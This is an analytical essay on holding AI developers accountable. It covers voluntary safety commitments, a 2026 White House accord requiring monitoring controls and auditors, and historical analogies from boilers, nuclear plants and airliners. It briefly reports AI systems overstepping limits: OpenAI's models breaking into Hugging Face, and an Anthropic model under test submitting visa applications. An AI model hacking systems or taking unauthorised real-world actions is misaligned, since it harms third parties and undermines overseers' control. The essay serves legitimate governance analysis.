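Anthropic published the new text of its policy and defended it, so critics could compare the two versions. But under the policy, the company's board approves changes after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to help choose its directors, and nobody outside has to agree. Some American states have passed laws that enforce such frameworks, which makes the power to rewrite them more important.

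The rewrite also appears to conflict with the Seoul commitments. Anthropic agreed there not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds, but its new promise to delay depends partly on where its competitors stand. Anthropic might reply that it still sets its own thresholds, as the Seoul text allows, and no forum exists that could rule on the question.

### The White House accord of September 2026

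On 29 September 2026, seven months after Version 3.0, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, signed a new set of promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both the 2023 commitments and those in Seoul, did not sign.

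The two-page accord calls for each company to have four layers of checks. It contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the schedule.

| Layer | What the accord asks for | What the companies agreed in December |
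|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they do not hack into systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
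| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors and see that problems are fixed | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments, which put nobody in charge of checking whether a company had kept them. It gives that job to a team, an auditor and a committee of directors. The committee also gives each company an identifiable group of people responsible for getting problems fixed.

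The criterion for judging the controls is weaker. According to the text quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the team and the auditor are to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so weak controls could pass if they worked as planned. The clause on hacking is more definite. If the accord had been in force in the summer of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face would plainly have breached that clause.

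The auditors report to the board committee. Webindia123 mentions no recipient outside the company, although the accord's stated purpose is to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. A board can hold managers to account because it can question and dismiss them. But its members answer to shareholders, who may benefit from a breach if it gets a product out sooner.

An internal team also needs the power to halt work. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident. Under the accord, companies must "empower" the internal team. When Wang and colleagues scored trust and safety teams at 16 companies, they found evidence that the teams were empowered at only two,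 Google and Inflection.

### "Morally binding"

The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding". He gave reporters two reasons to expect compliance: if something goes wrong, "their companies are at stake", and the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

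The Hugging Face incident did not put OpenAI out of business, which weakens the first reason. The second reason would require companies to know what happens inside their rivals. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work on standards, but under the accord each company's auditor reports to that company's own board, so a rival would still depend on what the company chose to share.

The December deadlines give competitors and journalists something to check. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, the news site that first reported the dates, as writing that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan, however, describes the pledges as still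 voluntary, which fits the accord better.

The schedule also leaves the more important steps without deadlines. The companies must hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, the companies also have no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards. The White House wrote that the companies "will aim" to meet the measures, and it has not defined the "critical areas" in which the new controls are supposed to monitor models.

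The government can also apply pressure in other ways. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that in October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traced the task force's first action to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force's demand is closer to a forum than anything in the 2023 commitments, since an official body was demanding an account. The administration, which imposed export controls over Anthropic's models in June, can also hurt a company without a penalty clause. But a developer can't know in advance what such a government will refuse to tolerate, which is the problem the arbitrariness claim describes.

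### The Dumfries House Principles

In early December 2026 several developers signed another set of promises in Britain, the ten Dumfries House Principles. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. King Charles III had invited companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland about two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text.

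LaCasse reports that the companies agreed to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. Other principles concern the environment, prudence, fairness and human dignity. It is unclear whether the principles are binding on anyone.

The Dumfries House Principles are so broad that they are difficult to break. Wang and colleagues had trouble deciding what counted as protecting children or advancing privacy, and "prudence" would be no easier to score. The principles may still be useful as a public statement that critics can later quote against a company. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, went beyond their general language when he said that AI should be a tool and not an "unaccountable, fully autonomous, or conscious entity". Critics would quote that statement too if Google ever built something that looked like such an entity.

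### The argument over self-regulation

Supporters of the White House accord mostly present it as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

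Huang went further in his defence, saying that there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" and that the companies were "moving together as one". If that were true, the developers would have little need for an accord. Amodei, who signed the same document, told reporters that AI carried "very real risks" and that ways of dealing with them were still under discussion.

Critics doubt that the companies can police themselves. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and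 asks who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is still fair.

The best argument for the accord is that without it there would probably have been neither an agreement nor a law. Duball describes Congress as deadlocked and Trump as opposed to federal legislation. The companies and the White House produced the accord within eleven weeks of Hugging Face's disclosure, far faster than Congress was likely to pass a law. But a voluntary agreement can make a law less likely if legislators think it has the problem under control. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that a public pledge can give the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing.

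Most of the Seoul signatories published frameworks, and Anthropic released a model with safeguards that no law required, so Pascal's position is too strong if it means that promises achieve nothing. But companies have kept their promises most reliably when the promised act required little sacrifice and was easy for outsiders to see. Given that record, all six companies will probably have hired an auditor by the end of December 2026 or soon after. It is much less certain that they will let the auditor delay a release, which is not among the accord's commitments.

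## How boilers, nuclear plants and airliners came under binding standards

AI developers have been making safety promises to governments only since 2023, which is too recent to show whether a standard remains an aspiration if no one enforces it. Steam boilers, nuclear plants and airliners have much longer records, and all three came under binding standards in different ways. State governments enforced boiler standards, and nuclear companies put pressure on one another. For airliners, a federal agency relied heavily on the manufacturer to check its own work.

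### Steam boilers

Steam pressure can burst a weak boiler with enough force to bring down a building. In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, took these figures from the records of an insurer, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company.

Hartford had opened in 1866, the year after the steamboat Sultana exploded. According to Design World, Hartford's inspectors set high standards for building and inspecting boilers. The company had to pay when an insured boiler exploded, so it had good reason to look for faults. It could refuse to insure a careless owner, but it had no power over owners who bought no insurance. Owners were also free to ignore the code for testing boilers that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 1884.

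On 20 March 1905 a boiler explosion brought down the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the wreckage caught fire. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 117. ASME's *Engineering History* credits it with prompting Massachusetts to set up a five-member Board of Boiler Rules, which published its boiler laws in 1908. The board's rules were specific. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* cites one that limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch, which anyone could check with a pressure gauge.

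ASME began work on a fuller code in 1911. Edward Meier, the ASME president who proposed it, also ran a boiler company, and the chairman of the code committee had served on the Massachusetts board. According to ASME, the volunteers who wrote the code came from manufacturers, boiler users, government agencies and other interested groups. ASME published the code in 1915, and most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote it into law.

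This history supports Mueller and Yoo's view that private experts should draft technical standards, but it doesn't justify leaving companies free to ignore those standards, since the states made the boiler code compulsory. The code set the requirements, government and insurance inspectors could check whether a boiler met them, and owners and manufacturers could be held responsible and punished under state law.

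It is unclear how many explosions the code prevented. ACHR News, a trade publication, reports more than 21,000 accidents involving boilers and other pressure vessels in the United States since 1990. But that category is much wider than the boiler explosions Hartford counted, so comparing the two figures cannot show a trend. Factories also replaced many steam engines with electric motors in the early twentieth century, which would have reduced explosions there even without a code.

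The evidence is better for steamboats, which came under federal law much earlier. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* uses data on explosions, deaths and river traffic to test the effect of two laws. The 1838 law did not noticeably reduce explosions, while the 1852 law had a dramatic initial effect. But boilers had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning. The study suggests that the federal government may have done more for safety by researching boilers and publishing the results than by regulating them.

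Steamboat safety improved before any law had much effect, which counts against the strongest version of the aspiration claim. Boat owners had their own reasons to take care, since an explosion could destroy the boat. An AI developer may lose much less if its model harms strangers.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting regulatory requirements was not enough, and that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation whose board consists mainly of utility executives. INPO influences utilities through peer pressure. It has no legal authority over them, as the GAO, Congress's audit office, pointed out in *NRC's Relationship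 With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the first in-depth account of how this changed the industry. Before the accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards they recognised that a badly run plant anywhere threatened them all, and united against what Rees calls "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

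The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) says INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team usually had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other plants for that one inspection. None of the last group could work for the utility under inspection. The team spent two weeks studying site data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two weeks writing and reviewing its report.

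INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of plants received a 1, between 40% and 50% a 2, and most of the rest a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and no plant had received that grade since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO announced only the plants with a 1.

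This meeting fits Bovens's definition of a forum unusually well. The executives had to explain themselves to people who understood the subject. A bad grade also cost money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual company that insured their plants against damage and lost power, charged less for plants with the best grades. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and in practice it would probably have lost its cover.

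INPO also had a regulator behind it. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and stern letters but was not satisfied with the plant's response. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, eventually ordered a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Utilities learned from this case that INPO had real power, although it had needed the NRC to shut the plant down.

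INPO could sometimes get companies to act without a formal order. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay their start-up. If a member is unresponsive, INPO's current policy is to approach the chief executive, then if necessary the board of directors, and then to suspend membership. INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) adds that if INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it makes sure that someone reports it to the NRC.

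The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that self-policing can supplement a regulator but cannot replace one, and it cited an example from finance. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis.

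INPO keeps its grades and reports from the public. It told GAO that publicity would make plant staff less candid and encourage utilities to do only what the rules required. This argument is plausible, but secrecy could also leave the public unaware of safety problems that utilities knew about. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway.

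So private accountability can bind companies without much transparency, as long as the people they report to can act on the information. AI developers, by contrast, currently tend to publish reports that no one has the power to act on.

INPO's record is good, but its effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed after Three Mile Island. The industry greatly reduced its emergency shutdowns, and the commission reported that radiation accident rates had fallen by a factor of six since the 1980s. The commission concluded only that INPO "does appear" to have helped, and noted the Union of Concerned Scientists' complaint that INPO depends on money from the companies it inspects.

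INPO and the NRC also failed to prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* cites the NRC inspector general's finding that senior officials had held off ordering a shutdown the previous autumn, partly to protect the plant's finances. Industry self-policing is weaker when the regulator hesitates to use its powers. The Center on Global Energy Policy reported in February 2026 that developments over the past year had challenged the NRC's independence.

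### Which of INPO's conditions AI developers share

AI developers share some of the conditions that helped INPO succeed. INPO has only 22 members, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. The developers can also afford to pay inspectors industry salaries, as INPO does.

An accident at one AI developer can hurt the others to some extent. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, executives at other AI companies demanded details, and Anthropic searched its own records. But AI companies compete for the same customers, so an accident at one may also send business to another. A nuclear utility traditionally had its region to itself and gained little from a neighbour's troubles. INPO's members still share information even where they now compete, which is encouraging, but they formed the habit before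 competition arrived.

Competition also makes peer inspection harder. INPO relies on engineers from one utility to inspect another's plant. If Google's engineers inspected OpenAI's unreleased models, they would see some of their rival's most valuable secrets. The Deepwater Horizon commission expected a similar problem in offshore drilling, where companies use more varied technology than nuclear plants do. It also noted that oil companies would want assurance that cooperating on safety did not break competition law.

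The oil industry's next steps are a warning about copying INPO. The commission recommended an independent safety institute, separate from the industry's lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute. The companies instead set up their Center for Offshore Safety inside the lobbying group. In *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*, the National Academies praised the centre as a strong step but judged that it was not independent. The oil companies adopted only part of the model even though they had money, a recent disaster and a government that controlled their access to the seabed.

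AI developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Thomas (2026) notes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to it, but that it lacks mandatory membership, legal authority and government oversight. Thomas, a law student, proposes adding all three. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body that every American brokerage firm must join. The Authority writes binding rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve, and can fine a firm or bar it from the market.

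Under Thomas's plan, a developer whose model scored above a threshold on a test of biological risk would have to do further tests before release. If it released the model without them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer. Because every developer would have to belong to the Forum, a careful one would no longer lose business to a rival that skipped the tests. This addresses the two-company problem more directly than INPO does, because INPO membership is in principle voluntary. Thomas acknowledges that a body with perhaps a dozen members would concentrate power, and proposes independent directors and strong protection for whistleblowers.

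The largest difference is that AI has no equivalent regulator. An American utility needs the NRC's permission to run a reactor, but a developer needs no comparable licence to train or release an AI model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing before release. The Trump administration publicly resisted anything resembling an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. Even a mandatory government evaluation may lack force. In the proposal the Institute for Security and Technology examined, the evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

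### The Boeing 737 MAX

A new airliner cannot enter service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that the design meets its rules. The agency delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, partly because governments struggle to match private salaries for the few people with the right expertise. During the design and certification of the 737 MAX, the vice president responsible for safety and compliance at Boeing's airliner division was also the lead administrator of this delegated work.

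The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Just over two years later, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 passengers and crew. The most detailed American investigation is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month inquiry that collected about 600,000 pages of records. The report also draws on the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident investigations.

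Both crashes involved new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. The day before the first crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air plane. On the plane's next flight, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to cut power to the control that MCAS was moving. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention this remedy.

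The next crew took off on 29 October 2018 without that information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

On paper, the MAX had all four links: the FAA had detailed rules, Boeing was clearly responsible, somebody checked the design, and the agency could refuse a certificate. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It attributed the weak oversight to regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to favour the company it regulated. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the main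 factors in the committee's report. The phrase refers to Boeing employees who had to represent the FAA's interests.

An independent inspector might not have prevented the crashes. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the agency's regulations, and if they were right, an inspector who applied the same rules might also have passed the plane. The committee concluded from their defence that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system itself was flawed.

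Independent inspection would still have helped on questions the rules did not settle. The committee also found that MCAS failed to meet its own design requirements and that Boeing had not told pilots about the system. An inspector with no stake in Boeing's schedule would have had less reason to overlook either problem. So both the criteria and the checking probably failed in this case.

The US Navy also polices itself, but it divides the work. The Deepwater Horizon commission describes the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, set up within 54 days of the loss of the submarine USS Thresher in 1963. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group enforces the safety rules. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost about one submarine every three years outside combat. By the time the commission reported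 in 2011, it had lost none certified under SUBSAFE. Submarines changed in other ways too, but the record suggests that an organisation can check its own work well if the checkers do not answer to the people under pressure to deliver.

### How far these histories apply to AI

The three cases support a moderate version of the aspiration claim. Steamboats became safer without effective enforcement, so accountability was not necessary for every improvement. But Hartford's voluntary inspections and ASME's first code left many boilers dangerous, and problems at Peach Bottom persisted despite INPO's warnings until the NRC shut the plant down. Some companies improved safety for their own reasons, but further improvements required someone with the power to impose consequences.

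People also study these industries because something went badly wrong in them. A standard that every company followed without enforcement would be unlikely to prompt a presidential commission, so these cases may exaggerate how often enforcement is necessary. The industries came under binding standards, or tightened them, largely in response to disasters, and AI developers could follow the same path only if the first AI disaster were small enough to learn from.

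These histories offer the least guidance on criteria. When Massachusetts wrote its boiler rules, engineers had decades of explosions to study and could measure pressure with a gauge. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Wasil's proposal of "affirmative safety" for AI developers, who would have to show that certain risks stayed below preset thresholds. This would place the burden of proof on the developer, as nuclear regulation does. But it requires a way to measure the risk, and Anthropic has found that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

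Enforcing a convenient measure instead could make matters worse. BP, which operated the Deepwater Horizon's well, reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In the same period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Investigators found that BP's managers had measured and rewarded preventing ordinary workplace injuries but neglected the procedures that prevent explosions. Similarly, an AI developer could improve its score on a test of harmful answers and still be poor at containing its models.

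INPO partly avoided this difficulty. It publishes performance objectives and criteria, but discourages box-ticking and relies on experienced engineers to judge how well a plant is run. Those engineers usually inspect reactors of a familiar design that stay in place for decades, whereas an inspector of AI models who returned after two years would find a different generation of them.

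## Holding developers to account when the criteria are unclear

An authority that judges an AI developer may have only general wording to apply, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risks, rather than a definite standard like the pressure limit in the Massachusetts boiler rules. The arbitrariness claim is that a penalty based on such wording is arbitrary.

A developer can follow a rule only if it can find out beforehand what the rule requires. Officials should treat like cases alike, but they can't do so reliably until someone has decided which features of a case matter. Without a criterion, they may judge a developer by how its release happened to turn out, or by how well it gets on with the government.

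### Fuller's inept king and the doctrine against vague laws

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), argued for knowable rules with a story about Rex, an inept king who fails in eight ways to make law. Rex decides every dispute without rules. He keeps his rules secret, applies them to past conduct and words them so that nobody understands them. His rules contradict one another, demand the impossible and change so often that his subjects cannot plan around them. His officials enforce something different from what he announced.

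Fuller saw the eight matching principles as an "internal morality of law", a label that *Declaring Law* (2025) notes was controversial. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought they were merely principles of effective rule-making, which a wicked government could also follow. Hart's view is enough to support the arbitrariness claim, because a duty that developers cannot understand will not guide what they do.

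Fuller did not want every duty to be precise. He warned that false clarity can do more damage than honest vagueness. He thought a general word such as "fairness" could have a definite meaning in commercial law because traders share practices that a court can consult. AI developers share some practices, such as isolating a model while they test its hacking ability, but they have had little time to develop others.

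In the United States, courts can strike down a law for being too vague. The Supreme Court did so in 1926 with an Oklahoma law that required state contractors to pay at least the current rate of wages in the locality. Paying less was a crime, but the law did not define how large the locality was or which of several wages was the current one. Courts later added that a vague law lets police, judges and juries make policy case by case, which invites discrimination.

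The Court applied the same reasoning to a regulator and two large companies in 2012. The Federal Communications Commission had tightened its policy on indecent broadcasts in 2004, and then ruled against Fox and ABC for programmes they had shown before the change. The Court did not strike down the new policy, but it set those rulings aside because the networks had no fair notice that a single swear word or a brief shot of nudity could break the rules.

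Companies nevertheless get less protection from this doctrine than individuals facing prison. The Court held in 1982 that laws regulating business may be less precise, partly because a company can study the law in advance and ask officials what it means. A large AI developer has lawyers who can ask, but the officials may not know the answer.

### When it pays to specify a duty in advance

Legislators could avoid much of this trouble by spelling out every duty beforehand, but that is expensive. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analyses when the expense is worthwhile. He distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a court or agency settles afterwards. For example, a speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Since a safety standard can take either form, "open duty" is a clearer name for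 what Kaplow calls a standard.

A rule usually costs more to write. An open duty costs more to use, because each company needs advice on what it means and each court must work out how it applies. Ignoring any effect on behaviour, the rule is cheaper overall when

W < n × (a + p × j)

W is the extra cost of writing the rule, n is the number of decisions it will govern, a is the extra cost of advice per decision under an open duty, p is the share of decisions that end in a dispute, and j is the extra cost of settling each dispute.

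Suppose a regulator could spend an extra $5 million writing a rule that specifies exactly which tests a developer must run before releasing a model. Without the rule, the developer spends an extra $200,000 on advice for each release, and one release in ten leads to a dispute that costs an extra $1 million to settle. The rule therefore saves an average of $300,000 per release and recovers its cost by the seventeenth. It saves $25 million net over 100 releases, but if there are only ten, a general duty that leaves the tests unspecified is $2 million cheaper.

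These figures are invented, but they show why the pace of AI development matters. Only releases made before the rule goes out of date count towards n. A rule about boiler pressure could govern thousands of boilers for decades, while a list of tests for AI models might be out of date within a year.

Kaplow's other point favours rules, because people are more likely to do what a rule requires when they can cheaply find out what that is. If the clearer rule in the example prevented one accident costing more than $2 million, it would be worth writing even for ten releases.

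Kaplow also separates when a decision is made from how detailed it is. A rule can be very short, such as Anthropic's rule that hacking tests should have no internet access by default, while a court can apply an open duty by weighing twenty factors. Clear criteria can therefore be short, but a short rule may forbid some harmless conduct and allow some dangerous conduct.

### When developers write the criteria

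If neither legislators nor a public body specifies a duty, the developer has to decide what to do. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (2026) warns that the developer's decision can become what the law means in practice. In its hypothetical example, a government agency uses AI to screen for fraud, but no standard sets out how many false accusations are acceptable, how carefully staff must review flagged cases or how accurate the system must be for different groups. The agency or its supplier writes documents describing how the system deals with each question. When the system wrongly flags people, courts and regulators turn to those documents because they have nothing else to judge the system against.

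Just Security blames unclear criteria partly on a shortage of people who understand both engineering and law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be accurate and open to human oversight, but it doesn't explain what a developer should do if the most accurate system is one that humans cannot effectively oversee. European standards bodies were supposed to supply such details but missed their deadline in August 2025. These bodies are often short of money, and companies that take part in their work have a reason to keep the specifications loose.

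The mechanism is plausible, but Just Security cites no case in which a court adopted a developer's documents as the standard for compliance, and it concedes that judges and regulators may reject them. The dispute over whether OpenAI broke its own safety framework resembles the mechanism Just Security describes, since both sides were arguing about what OpenAI's own text meant.

Criteria based on a developer's own promises satisfy Fuller's demand that rules be known in advance, because a company can hardly claim to be surprised by what it promised. But they can treat developers unequally. Suppose developer A promises outside testing before every release, developer B promises only internal testing, and both release equally dangerous models after internal tests alone. Only A has broken its promise, although both expose the public to the same risk. Holding A to account on this basis would probably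 encourage it to promise less next time.

Just Security's test for a rule is whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. To help rules meet this test, it recommends that lawyers and engineers draft them together from the start, and that research funders support concepts both professions can use. It accepts that neither change would be enough. It supports its diagnosis with three cases.

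### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office used an algorithm to score childcare benefit claims by their risk of fraud. The office wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and parents with immigrant backgrounds suffered disproportionately. Just Security argues that there was no outside benchmark that could have forced the office to correct the system before the harm built up.

The inquiries into the affair found failures beyond the missing benchmark. From 2012 the tax office treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the costs, according to NL Times (2020). It stopped their allowances without explanation and demanded repayment. The Associated Press quotes the parliamentary committee's finding that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could trigger a fraud investigation. Dutch News' *'Unparalleled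 wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reported that the office rarely looked at individual circumstances and that judges failed to protect the parents. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report* (2024) describes a later inquiry, which found that stricter fraud legislation had led agencies to take tougher action over mistakes that were often innocent.

Many of these parents therefore suffered because the criterion was clear but far too harsh. For years the highest administrative court let the tax office reclaim a whole allowance over a small shortfall. The court abandoned this reading of the law only in October 2019, when it allowed the office to consider whether a demand was proportionate. A duty that left more room for judgment would have served the parents better from the start.

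The arbitrary part was the choice of whom to investigate. The tax office treated dual nationality as a reason for suspicion and admitted that 11,000 people had received extra scrutiny because of it. Parents could not have learned this from the benefit rules. A forum can have a strict criterion for its verdicts and still act arbitrarily if it has no criterion, or a discriminatory one, for deciding which cases to open.

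The tax office was also subject to criteria. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data on nationality. The law it broke was in force while the harm was happening, but nobody enforced it in time. A published limit on false accusations would have helped only if someone outside the office had counted them.

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

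The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, but it defined both the systems and the duties of the companies behind them only in general terms. A government department was to supply the details later in regulations, without further debate in Parliament. Critics from industry, civil society, labour organisations and universities objected that they could not evaluate rules that did not exist yet. DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) confirms that the regulations never appeared.

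The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was prorogued, which ended all unfinished bills, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?* explains. An earlier privacy bill had died at the 2021 election. Just Security blames the act's lack of substance. The missing details may have slowed the bill until Parliament was prorogued, but it had other problems too. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* also lists the lack of consultation beforehand and definitions that did not match those of Canada's trading partners.

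The act is also a weak example of arbitrary accountability. If the department had published its regulations before anyone enforced them, developers would have known what to do. Members of Parliament, however, were being asked to vote for duties that officials had yet to write. That is a good objection to the bill, but it concerns who makes the law more than how an authority would judge a developer.

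### The four-fifths rule for hiring tests

American employment law offers a much longer record of working out what a general duty requires. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in hiring. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that this ban covers tests that look neutral but disproportionately exclude a protected group, unless the tests are related to the job. There was still no rule for how large a disparity had to be to count, or how an employer could show that a test was related to the job.

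In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies issued joint guidelines for judging whether employment tests discriminate. The agencies compare the share of applicants who pass in each group. If a group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, they generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The employer must then justify the test, normally with a study showing that it predicts or reflects job performance.

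The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) applies the rule to a personality test scored by an algorithm. In its example, 48 of 80 White applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%) advance to the next round. The second rate is half the first, well below four-fifths. The table varies these numbers and shows how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if the test treated both groups alike.

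| White applicants who advance | Black applicants who advance | Ratio of the rates | Four-fifths rule | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 50% | Flags the test | About 0.2% |
| 48 of 80 (60%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 79% | Flags the test | About 19% |
| 48 of 80 (60%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 83% | Does not flag it | About 30% |
| 4,800 of 8,000 (60%) | 2,000 of 4,000 (50%) | 83% | Does not flag it | Far below 0.1% |

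The third row has one more successful applicant than the second, which changes the result, though chance could easily explain the gap in either row. The test in the last row passes even though chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found that the rule misses many real cases of discrimination and often flags fair tests.

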